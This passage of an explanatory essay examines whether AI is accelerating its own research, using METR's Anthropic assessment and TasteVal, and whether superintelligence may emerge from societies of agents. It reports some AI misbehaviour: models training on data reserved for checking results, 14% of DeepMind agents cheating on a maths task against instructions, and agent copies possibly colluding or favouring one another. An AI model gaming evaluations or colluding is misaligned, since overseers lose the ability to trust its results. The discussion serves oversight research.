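They wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert being tested could only describe experiments in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results, so programming skill gave no advantage. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two experts attempted each problem without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and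 the best human attempt became the standard.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts might be slight or large. The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled about every three months since.

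The same runs show far less dramatic progress if one compares only the final results and ignores chip time. On that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at matching a good expert's result, but the quality of their final results has improved at the old pace. That quality may matter more for an intelligence explosion, which would soon require improvements that no expert could have found.

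Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers. Because they supplied the problems, TasteVal doesn't test the ability to decide which problem is worth months of work, which is a large part of what makes a senior researcher valuable.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task. Because everyone used AI, it can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI.

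Even if every researcher worked 1.8 times as fast at everything, AI as a whole would improve less than 1.8 times as fast, for two reasons given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, effective compute grows through larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. Second, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In Cotra's simple model these two inputs matter equally, so if the chips for experiments stay the same, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour, which is about 1.34 for a speed-up of 1.8.

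Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that each year the largest training runs use four times as much computing power and algorithms become six times as efficient. At those rates, if algorithmic progress ran 1.34 times as fast and computing power kept growing at the same rate, overall progress would speed up by about 19%.

The same calculation can start from a doubled pace and work back to the algorithmic progress it requires. At those rates, the effective compute behind the best models normally rises 24-fold in a year, so doubling the pace means a 576-fold rise. Larger training runs still supply only a factor of four, so algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 144, which is about 2.8 years of their usual progress. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes that algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast, which would take labour four to nine times as fast.

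METR thinks something like this doubling has happened at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

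Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR offers for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have scored worse than they deserved, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

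METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). The estimate led these forecasters, whose group, the AI Futures Project, wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to bring their forecasts forward sharply. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

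The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's estimates, though, so every doubt about them applies to it too. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust.

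Tadepalli (2026) thinks this estimate is too high. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and experimental compute makes it four times as fast. Once he counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but compute for experiments is separate from training compute.

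Part of the disagreement is about what to credit to AI, since in Tadepalli's account the company buys the extra chips because AI has made its researchers faster. The difference still matters for an intelligence explosion, because a loop that needs more chips has to wait until someone makes them.

### Data, chips and energy

The internet's text is nearly used up, but language models could learn from data they generate themselves, and Genewein and colleagues think this may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. For example, a model might attempt a thousand proofs, a proof checker could discard the faulty ones, and the next model could train on the rest. The checker adds information because the first model couldn't reliably tell its good proofs from its bad ones. Training on unfiltered output adds nothing comparable and can make a model worse. Models can also gather new data by acting in the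 real world, but robots and laboratories produce data no faster than the physical processes allow.

Spending on AI hardware cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, an industry that spent $10 billion this year would be spending about $95 trillion in ten years, which is most of the world's current annual output. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow seriously but not stop, because better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute at least fourfold each year on Genewein and colleagues' figures. A tenfold rise would then take about 20 months instead of one year.

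In the pessimistic case, these limits arrive together. Each better model might need far more computing power just as budgets level off and power companies struggle to connect new data centres. Genewein and colleagues consider a thousandfold rise in effective compute by the end of the decade credible, but they also take seriously the possibility that current methods will reach their natural limits by then.

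### Ideas that get harder to find

Chips have improved at a fairly steady rate for half a century only because the industry kept hiring more people to improve them. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each advance will need a larger workforce than the last.

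AI could supply that workforce quickly. If the amount of AI labour rises in line with effective compute, at tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. That rate includes gains from better algorithms, which might become harder to find. But even with no algorithmic progress, growth in hardware and spending would provide the increase in about 26 months, compared with the more than 40 years it took the chip industry.

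The comparison is too favourable to AI in one way, because a faster research programme also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A fairer comparison would use the number of researchers needed for each step. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, so each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the last. Doubling software efficiency can double the AI workforce, which would be more than enough if software ideas became scarce at the same rate.

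They may become scarce much faster. Returns to research have held up unusually well in hardware, and the record for AI software is much shorter.

Cotra applies the same reasoning to Anthropic. When progress runs at twice the old pace, difficulty rises faster but the number of people still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing boost to hold the new pace. She guesses that labour must now be about ten times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic, so the agreement is only weak support for her model.

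A tenfold speed-up of this kind is also better than having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people.

### Waiting for experiments

More thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent thinking and coding and half waiting for results. An AI that thinks and codes a hundred times as fast would still need just over five weeks. A million extra copies wouldn't help much either, because each experiment depends on the results of the last, and all the copies share the same chips.

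Experiments may also need more and more compute. Some changes help a small model but not a large one, so researchers sometimes have to test them near full scale. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadrupled each year while the compute for experiments only tripled, the number of full-scale tests a company could run would fall by a quarter each year.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing power in research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows the speed-up from a hundred times as much labour with no extra computing power, if both inputs start out equally important.

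| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.6 | 36 times |

Cotra's model uses an elasticity of 1. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, looking at how each company's mix of researchers and computing power changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Using total research compute, they got an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion on existing chips. When they measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the leading models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would prevent an explosion.

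The answer depends almost entirely on whether researchers have to experiment at full scale, and we can't determine that from the companies' spending. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and none of them had close to a hundred times more labour than its chips could keep busy. An elasticity that fits small changes may also not hold for enormous ones.

The best reply to the argument that experiments are a bottleneck is that AI can choose them more carefully, which is what TasteVal measures. Its multiplier is based on the time one chip spends running one experiment after another, so a score of 2.3 means the model reached the expert's result in less than half the experimental time on the same hardware. A bigger cluster wouldn't have the same effect, because it allows more experiments in each round but no more rounds of learning from them. But TasteVal's experiments fit within 40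 hours on a single chip, and nobody has tested whether a model's advantage carries over to a run that occupies a whole data centre for weeks.

Evidence from inside the companies is thin. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR could examine experiments.

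### New concepts, and answers nobody can grade

Some sceptics argue that a model trained on human writing can only recombine the concepts in that writing. Science sometimes advances because someone invents a new concept, such as entropy or natural selection, and these sceptics think a machine that cannot do this would eventually run out of things to discover.

AI can find things people haven't thought of, so the claim is too strong if it means otherwise. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without any human games and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. More recently, AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips, as well as the mathematical proofs mentioned earlier. In most of these cases, however, people had posed the problem and decided what would count as solving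 it. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR are a small sign that framing a new question remains harder for them.

AI research may not need many new concepts, since most past gains in algorithms came from small changes, which models are already good at finding. If the sceptics are right, AI could keep speeding up its own research for a long time by improving today's methods, then stall when further progress requires a different kind of AI.

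The difficulty of grading is more pressing because it already affects which abilities improve. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so something has to score each answer. When no program can do this, people have to, and once a model is better than its judges at a task, the judges may reward answers that only look right.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that AI progress has accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without outside tools, though Epoch AI has too little early data to be sure. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated at all.

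People can sometimes judge work they could not have produced. Someone who doesn't understand a chess program's moves can still see that it wins, and a company can tell that a new training method works if it yields a better model on the same chips. This makes AI research easier to automate than most fields. But someone still has to decide what "better" means. If it means higher scores on tests with checkable answers, automated research could produce systems that excel at those tests but are much less impressive at other tasks.

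Models also find ways to raise a score without doing the work. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor inspect every TasteVal run, then confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models, but TasteVal's problems are designed to be easy to check. A model that could do research beyond human level might find shortcuts that neither the auditor nor the people checking its findings would recognise.

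### Could acceleration last?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these limits to dispute the claim that self-improving AI will accelerate for long enough to become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else, and that physics limits what hardware can do. He also argues that growth rates that keep rising are rare and seldom last, so anyone who predicts them needs unusually good evidence. He finds the arguments of Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers too weak to provide it.

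He also points out that chess ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts rose at a roughly steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If intelligence behaves the same way, even explosive growth in effective compute would make AI only gradually smarter.

Chess ratings are a doubtful example because their scale is logarithmic. Weather forecasts are a better example for Thorstad, since an extra day of accurate prediction is worth about the same on any sensible scale. The arithmetic on chips suggests that his point about ideas getting harder to find is weaker when AI supplies the researchers. His point about bottlenecks has held up best, because Whitfill and Wu could not rule out an elasticity near zero.

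Most current defenders of an intelligence explosion also make a weaker claim than the one Thorstad rejects. Genewein and colleagues agree with him that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. An explosion that squeezed several years of progress into one and then died away would be consistent with nearly everything he says, and would still be too fast for institutions to keep up.

Thorstad wrote before there was any direct evidence of acceleration, and METR's assessment now provides some. But a single doubling of the pace could still be a one-off. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show one jump, at a model called Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, but those scores cover only a short period.

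Another year of data would help a good deal. If Cotra is right, Anthropic could hold its present pace without extra compute only if AI kept contributing more, so even a constant rate of progress would be a sign that the feedback loop was working. If progress rose to three or four times the historical rate while chip purchases grew no faster than before, that would be very hard to explain without the loop.

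## Could superhuman intelligence come from many agents and people together?

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from companies improving their own models. Some researchers, several of them at Google, think superhuman intelligence is more likely to come from many AI agents and people working together than from a single model. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They consider the older idea of one huge mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further and suggest that AGI itself may first appear as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model.

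Groups of agents can do things that their members can't, and the first ASI may well be a group. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and recursive self-improvement. There is much weaker evidence that people would have to be part of the group, or that its members would stay separate. Both claims rest on an interpretation of history, a finding about how today's models reason, and a forecast.

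### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit that could think on a larger scale, not from better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved coordination into institutions that outlast their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Language models would be the next step, because they learn from the accumulated record of human communication.

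The essay with Manyika starts the series much earlier, with multicellular life. "Symbiotic" in its title recalls symbiogenesis, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes as several organisms combining into a new form of life.

Writing and bureaucracy fit the argument best. Human brains have hardly changed in the past 5,000 years, yet states came to run armies, canals and tax systems that no individual could have held in mind. Language fits less well, because our ancestors' brains also roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and nobody knows how much of the gain in ability came from larger brains and how much from language. Citing the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, Evans and colleagues also state that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat, but this is disputed. Alex DeCasien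 and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

The pattern might not continue with AI. Evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to improve a brain, so for most of history organisation was the only thing people could improve quickly. Engineers can improve an AI model in months, and much of the rise in AI ability over the past decade has come from larger and better-trained individual models, a kind of improvement the historical argument leaves out.

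An ASI also has to surpass a whole field of experts at virtually everything, whereas the grain system surpassed its scribes at only one job. To qualify, a society of people and agents would need to outperform the best organisations that people have already built.

### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues take their main experimental evidence from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The paper compares reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. Kim and colleagues gave more than 8,000 problems to the ordinary models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then used another AI model to label the written reasoning. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions, switched perspective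 and reconciled conflicting views far more often than the ordinary models, even after allowing for their longer output. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

The researchers tested whether the conversational style caused better answers in a smaller, eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27% to 55%.

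They also trained small models by rewarding correct answers but not conversation, and the models still became more conversational. Models first trained on written dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues. In one comparison, the dialogue group had reached about 38% accuracy when the monologue group was at about 28%.

The experiments are good evidence that a model reasons better when it questions itself. Doubling accuracy is a large effect, though it was measured on one puzzle and one small model. A burst of surprise might work simply by making the model check its arithmetic and try another route, which wouldn't require anything like separate characters.

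This result is weak evidence about societies, because the voices in a model's reasoning share the same knowledge, the same goal and every word that the others produce. Real societies are difficult to run because people have private information, can gain by lying, and must spend time and effort coordinating. None of these problems arises within a single model. If one model can supply much of the benefit of a debate by itself, the result even gives some reason to think that separate debaters are less necessary.

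Evans and colleagues are more careful about design. They compare the reasoning of today's AI models to the transcript of a single town-hall meeting, whereas effective human groups have hierarchy, specialists and structured disagreement. Researchers have studied such groups for a century, but AI developers have barely used their findings. Applying those findings to AI is a sensible research programme, but it needs tests on actual groups of agents.

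The broad definition of a society also makes the forecast hard to test. If one model's reasoning already counts as a society, so would a lone superintelligence in one company's data centre, and the forecast would be right whatever happened. A testable version would be that people and separately controlled agents will outperform the best single system on the same computing budget. The number of agents is easier to assess. Hundreds of billions, or dozens for each person, is plausible within a decade at the growth rates for effective compute that Genewein and colleagues use.

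### How a group can outperform its members

The simplest advantage of a group is that its members' mistakes can cancel out. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

For numerical estimates, a standard formula shows how much variety matters. If the errors of n estimators have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as good as that of

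n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimators. With ρ at 0.2, ten estimators are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under five. No number of them is ever worth more than five. Copies of the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so a million of them voting on a question may add very little.

Division of labour helps even when every member has the same abilities. A copy of a model that has spent a month on one company's accounts has information that other copies lack, and no copy can keep every company's accounts in its working memory. Several copies can also work at the same time. A market can coordinate them without anyone understanding the whole system, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued of human economies in 1945. For example, an agent with spare computing power can sell it to one with an urgent job, and each needs only the price to decide whether to trade.

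Some groups go beyond trading and behave like agents, with their own judgements and aims. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release some software, and their rule is to release it only if it is both secure and fast.

| | Is it secure? | Is it fast? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
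| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers follow the rule, but the majority's answers break it. The group could avoid this by voting only on security and speed and letting the rule settle the rest. It would then release software that two of its three members want to hold back. A reasonable procedure can therefore lead a group to a decision that most of its members reject.

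When many AI instances work together, it is hard to say what counts as a single AI. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, proposes treating groups of instances that take coordinated action as organisations. One can then ask about a group's power or values, as one would for a firm or a state. The underlying model would be a poor guide to either, just as the biology of a company's staff is a poor guide to the company's aims.

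The most powerful mechanism is reinvestment. Suppose a larger group allows finer specialisation, so that output per agent grows in proportion to N^s, where N is the number of agents and s is a small number. Total output is then proportional to N^(1+s). If the group spends a fixed share of it on more agents, N grows as follows:

dN/dt = k × N^(1+s)

This is the growth equation for an intelligence explosion, with r equal to 1 + s. With k = 1 per year, a group that gains nothing from size (s = 0) grows 148-fold in five years. If s is 0.1, it grows 1,024-fold in that time, and the equation has an asymptote at ten years. If s is −0.1, so that size makes each agent slightly less productive, the group grows only 58-fold. Even the fast case would slow when the chips ran out. But a society of agents could grow faster than exponentially without any member becoming more intelligent, as long as the gains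 from specialisation exceed the costs of coordination.

### What happens as agents are added

The work of coordinating agents grows quickly with their number. If every agent talks to every other, ten agents need 45 channels and a thousand need almost half a million. Managers reduce the number of channels, but every summary they pass on leaves out some information.

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours. Ten of those hours have to happen in sequence, and any number of agents can share the other 90. Each agent also adds six minutes of coordination that delays everyone, so n agents finish in 10 + 90/n + 0.1n hours. The last column of the table shows the same job with a hundredth of the coordination time per agent.

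| Agents | Hours, at 6 minutes of coordination per agent | Hours, at 3.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 11.0 |
| 300 | 40.3 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 110.1 | 11.1 |

If coordination takes six minutes per member, a team of 30 is fastest, and a thousand agents are slower than one. Faster coordination makes a team of 300 worthwhile, but it saves only about five more hours because the sequential part still takes ten hours.

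Experiments with real agents show similarly mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google study described in Fortune (2025), reports 180 controlled experiments with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on four kinds of task, with the same computing budget for single agents and teams. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams whose members worked without checking one another multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed the work.

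The same study found that once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems in a task, adding more agents helped little or made results worse. This seems to count against the distributed account, since better models would leave less for a team to add. But people will give better models harder jobs, and a single agent may fail at most of those too, so teams may remain useful. The models in the study are also about a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

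Teams of agents succeed partly because they use more text. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of agents beat a single agent by 90% on its internal research test. It also reported that teams use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and that on a related test the amount of text explained about 80% of the variation in performance. A team may still be the only practical way to use that much text on one problem, because a single agent's working memory fills up. But Fortune notes that the cost sometimes makes a job not worth automating.

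Research on human scientific teams gives another reason for caution. Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Large teams tended to build on recent, popular ideas, while small teams more often opened new directions. The study is observational, and large teams may choose different projects. Still, the finding raises a problem for Evans's later forecast, because doubts about whether AI can pass human level are mostly about whether it can produce new ideas. A designer of agent societies could respond by running a great many small teams, which is much easier to do with software than with scientists.

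Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on agents passing thresholds of coordination as well as skill, so tests of models working alone miss much of what matters. If they are right, an improvement in how agents share work could have a sudden economic effect even in a year when the models barely changed.

### General ability assembled from narrower agents

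A group of agents might also become generally intelligent before any of its members do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this "patchwork AGI". For example, when a user asks for an assessment of a company, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures, a third run the statistics, and a fourth assign the work and assemble the report, even though none of them could do the whole job alone. As more agents with different tools and permissions join, the group might be able to do more kinds of jobs, until it can do most cognitive work.

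Such a threshold would be easy to miss. A laboratory that tested each agent separately would find only narrow abilities, and the last component needed to cross it might be something ordinary, such as a better directory for finding the right agent.

Bratton and colleagues see early signs of this in current products. Neely (2026) reports in *Agent networks* that they observe the best agents already dividing work among several models, and that they find good orchestration can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model. They expect the intelligence of such networks to lie in the rules, precedents and feedback of the scaffold that connects the agents.

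The members of such a group may not need to be narrow specialists. The best general-purpose models currently lead at almost every task, so a patchwork would have few specialist models to combine. Agents differ mainly in their tools, data and permissions. A network of them may therefore reach general ability only slightly before its best member does. The safety problem would remain, because a well-connected group can have access and powers that no single member has.

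Tomašev and colleagues propose a "sandbox economy" as the main safeguard. In this market, agents would deal with one another behind a barrier that separates them from the ordinary economy. The barrier could block all transactions with the outside or allow some under supervision. Inside it, agents would have verifiable identities and reputations, auditors could inspect records of their dealings, and automatic controls could halt runaway activity. Each agent would also have to meet a basic safety standard before taking part.

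These tools are familiar from financial regulation and would make bad behaviour easier to trace. The barrier is the weak point because there would be constant pressure to open it. A sealed market is of little use to someone who wants an agent to book a flight or buy shares. The measures would also have to be in place in time. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that, without deliberate action, an agent economy will emerge by accident and spill over into the human one. Baronchelli agrees and adds that nobody seems to be in charge of preventing this.

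### Rules and roles for agents

Evans and colleagues want to govern agents the way people govern one another. Companies now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of interacting agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, which relies on roles and rules. A court, for example, works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, one agent might propose a payment, another approve it and a third audit both, with no agent able to do more than one of these jobs.

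They extend the idea to government. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether another branch's risk assessments met constitutional standards. People would fill some of the roles and AI systems others. They base this design on the separation of powers, so that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself.

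The software example above shows why something like this is necessary. Even if each of the three agents is careful and honest, their procedure could still release software that most of them wanted to hold back. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues more generally that building well-behaved AI one model at a time will not be enough once agents collaborate.

Human institutions depend on people being different. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor have separate careers and reputations, and a judge rarely shares all the prejudices of either. If copies of one model filled all the positions, they might share the same blind spot, or even favour one another. A hundred auditors who all overlook the same problem are no more likely to catch it than one. Institutional alignment would therefore need agents from different developers, or at least with very different training, and each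 would still have to be fairly trustworthy.

The best illustration so far is a Google DeepMind study described in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat, but 14% did, while about a quarter started auditing, boycotting or complaining. All the agents ran on the same Gemini model, so the model alone did not determine how each one behaved. The objections are more impressive because nobody had set out to study cheating or assigned any agents to object.

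The objections did not stop cheating from spoiling the exercise. It spread in less than half an hour through a shared library meant to help the agents learn from one another's work. The agents had a rule against cheating but almost no way to enforce it, so complaining had little effect. This was one run of one experiment, and the percentages could easily be different in another. Still, it suggests that a group of agents can partly police itself, and that whatever lets agents share good ideas will spread bad ones just as fast.

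Assigning roles also doesn't settle who is accountable for the result. Bratton and colleagues hold that how well a role is performed doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a group fills it. Neely agrees about the quality of the work but argues that a named person has to be accountable for the whole system.

### Why copies might merge

The most serious objection is that AI systems may have no reason to remain a society. Seb Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, had argued that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition, not from lone geniuses. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is true of people, but only because of human limitations. According to the essay, people specialise because one head can't hold everything, and they need prices and contracts because they can't look inside one another's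 minds. They also learn slowly and teach badly.

Software has few of these limits. An operator can copy one system's weights, the numerical settings that store what it has learned, into another, so such minds could split into copies and merge again as needed. The essay questions why they would "remain separate enough to need trade." It applies the same criticism to other accounts of AI as an economy, including Drexler's AI services. Its main evidence is that the leading models are the best available at nearly everything. When someone builds a better specialist system, the next general model tends to absorb the improvement.

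Several readers replied that sharing what one copy learns may become harder once AI systems learn continually on the job, as people do. If each copy adjusts its own weights as it works, their weights diverge. An operator could still clone a whole system but might not be able to transfer a single skill from one copy to another. If a copy keeps what it has learned as text in its working memory, it can pass the text on, but the receiver's memory eventually fills up. The author answers that a summary would usually be enough, and that most jobs require little special knowledge, since people become competent at them within about three years.

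Another reply is that giving a model instructions and background for a job already makes it a specialist. A leading model may be the best at both tax law and chemistry, but any one copy is usually working on only one of them and has been given the relevant documents. This seems right about current systems, but it supports the distributed account less than it appears to, because a million copies with the same origin and owner are more like the departments of one company than a society.

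Distrust is a better reason for agents to stay separate. One reader compared accepting another system's weights to installing a stranger's software, which takes work to integrate and may be malicious. A bank's agent would be reckless to merge with a borrower's, even if merging were technically easy. Companies would also refuse to give rivals weights that cost them billions of dollars.

The objection is therefore much stronger within a single organisation than between organisations. One company's agents may come to share so much that trade among them makes no sense, while agents with different owners still bargain, sign contracts and check each other's claims. How plural the future is would then depend largely on how many owners there are, which in turn depends on how concentrated power becomes. It would depend much less on intelligence being social by nature.

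### Why "distributed" means neither slow nor safe

A network of people and agents may advance more gradually than a machine that redesigns itself if every important step waits for a person. In the table of working hours, the ten sequential hours limited the team's speed however many agents it had. If those hours were spent on human review, dropping the review would be the quickest way to speed up the team, and competitors would have a strong incentive to do so.

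No other part of a distributed system has to be slow. An operator can add a thousand copies in an afternoon, and the equation for reinvestment allows growth faster than exponential. The two accounts also overlap. The 10,000 AI researchers in the usual story of an intelligence explosion are a collective, and Anthropic's staff and their agents already form a mixed collective of people and AI. Genewein and colleagues treat their four routes to ASI as compatible, so better coordination could speed up recursive self-improvement, and the improved models could then coordinate even better. An open network would differ from a company's internal one in who took part and who controlled it, but it would not have to be slower.

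Having many agents doesn't guarantee safety either. Spreading them among different owners protects against one flawed system controlling everything, but it also allows harm that no participant intended. On 6 May 2010, automated traders that were extremely simple by current standards helped to drive the main American share index down by about 9% within minutes, before it recovered most of the loss. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that even basic learning algorithms can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. One of the LessWrong readers described an extreme case in which a billion copies of a well-meaning AI each try to do good in their own area and together still destroy the world.

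Evans and colleagues warn that preparing for a single superintelligence leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Tests of single systems would also miss dangers that appear only when agents interact. But governments could just as easily make the opposite mistake of preparing only for many agents, since rules for markets and institutions would offer little protection against one system that could outwit all the others. A leading company could have a very capable model and also release millions of agents based on it, so governments may have to deal with both at once.

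A distributed system may be harder to stop than a single model. A company can switch off a model that runs in its own data centres, but no one has the authority to switch off a network with thousands of owners in dozens of countries. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Someone who lost a job or a loan through a chain of agents on several platforms might find that each had followed its own rules and that no one could reverse the decision.

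## What would it mean for AI to become a utility?

The agents in such networks would mostly run on models rented from a handful of companies. The price of any given ability is falling so fast that this rented intelligence could plausibly become something like mains electricity. The comparison is much weaker for the newest models, which keep getting more expensive to run and which competing firms may feel they have to buy.

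AI would be a utility in the full sense if it met five conditions: the product was standard enough that a unit from any supplier did the same work, customers paid by the unit, they could switch suppliers easily, nearly everyone had access to it, and customers decided what to use it for, as a household decides whether to run a lamp or a drill. AI companies already charge by the unit, usually the token (a fragment of text a few characters long), but the other four conditions are only partly met.

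### From computer time to metered intelligence

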